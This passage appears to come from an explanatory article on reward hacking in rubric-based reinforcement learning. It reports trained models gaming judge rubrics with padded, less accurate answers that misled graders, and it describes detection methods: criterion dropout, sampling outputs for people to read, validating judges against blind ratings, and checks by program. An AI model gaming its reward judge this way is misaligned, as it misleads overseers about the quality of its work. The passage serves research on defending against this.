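The grading criteria could also mislead the panel. After medical training with the stronger judge, panel members who graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel members judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised errors or padding. A developer should therefore have the gold judge grade some answers without the training rubric,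 because a second judge using the same rubric would overlook the same problems.

Changing the rubric during training can help too. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, the average gold score late in training was 57.4% when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 50.4% when none were. The score still fell 16 points from its peak with half dropped, compared with 21.5 points with none dropped.

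Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether a judge from another company would have caught the misleading answers, because their gold judge and the Arena-Hard judge were both OpenAI models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an environment for testing safeguards against reward hacking. It plants known biases in the training judge, so researchers know what a detector should find.

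### Reading samples and checking answers

People reading the outputs found the misleading answers that the gold scores didn't reveal. If a problem is common, finding it doesn't take much reading. When 5% of a policy's outputs have the problem, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When only 1% do, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. People should keep reading outputs throughout training, and a sudden jump in the gold score, like the one after step 700, is a good reason to read more.

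People can also check whether the gold judge is still accurate on the trained policy's answers. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from training runs without knowing the judge's scores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 between the judge and the researchers, close to the 0.807 among the researchers themselves. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used its scores to track changes in harmfulness during training, not to measure absolute levels.

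Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge as the reference standard. Lyu and colleagues used a program to compare each final answer with the known solution, and kept the result out of the reward. The program agreed with a blind human check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. They counted an output as exploitation only if it was a known type of worthless response, the program marked it wrong, and the judge accepted it. A developer can mix such problems into a training run that otherwise depends on a judge, and watch for answers that the judge accepts and the program rejects. This won't reveal a strategy that works only on essays or medical advice, where no program can check the answer.
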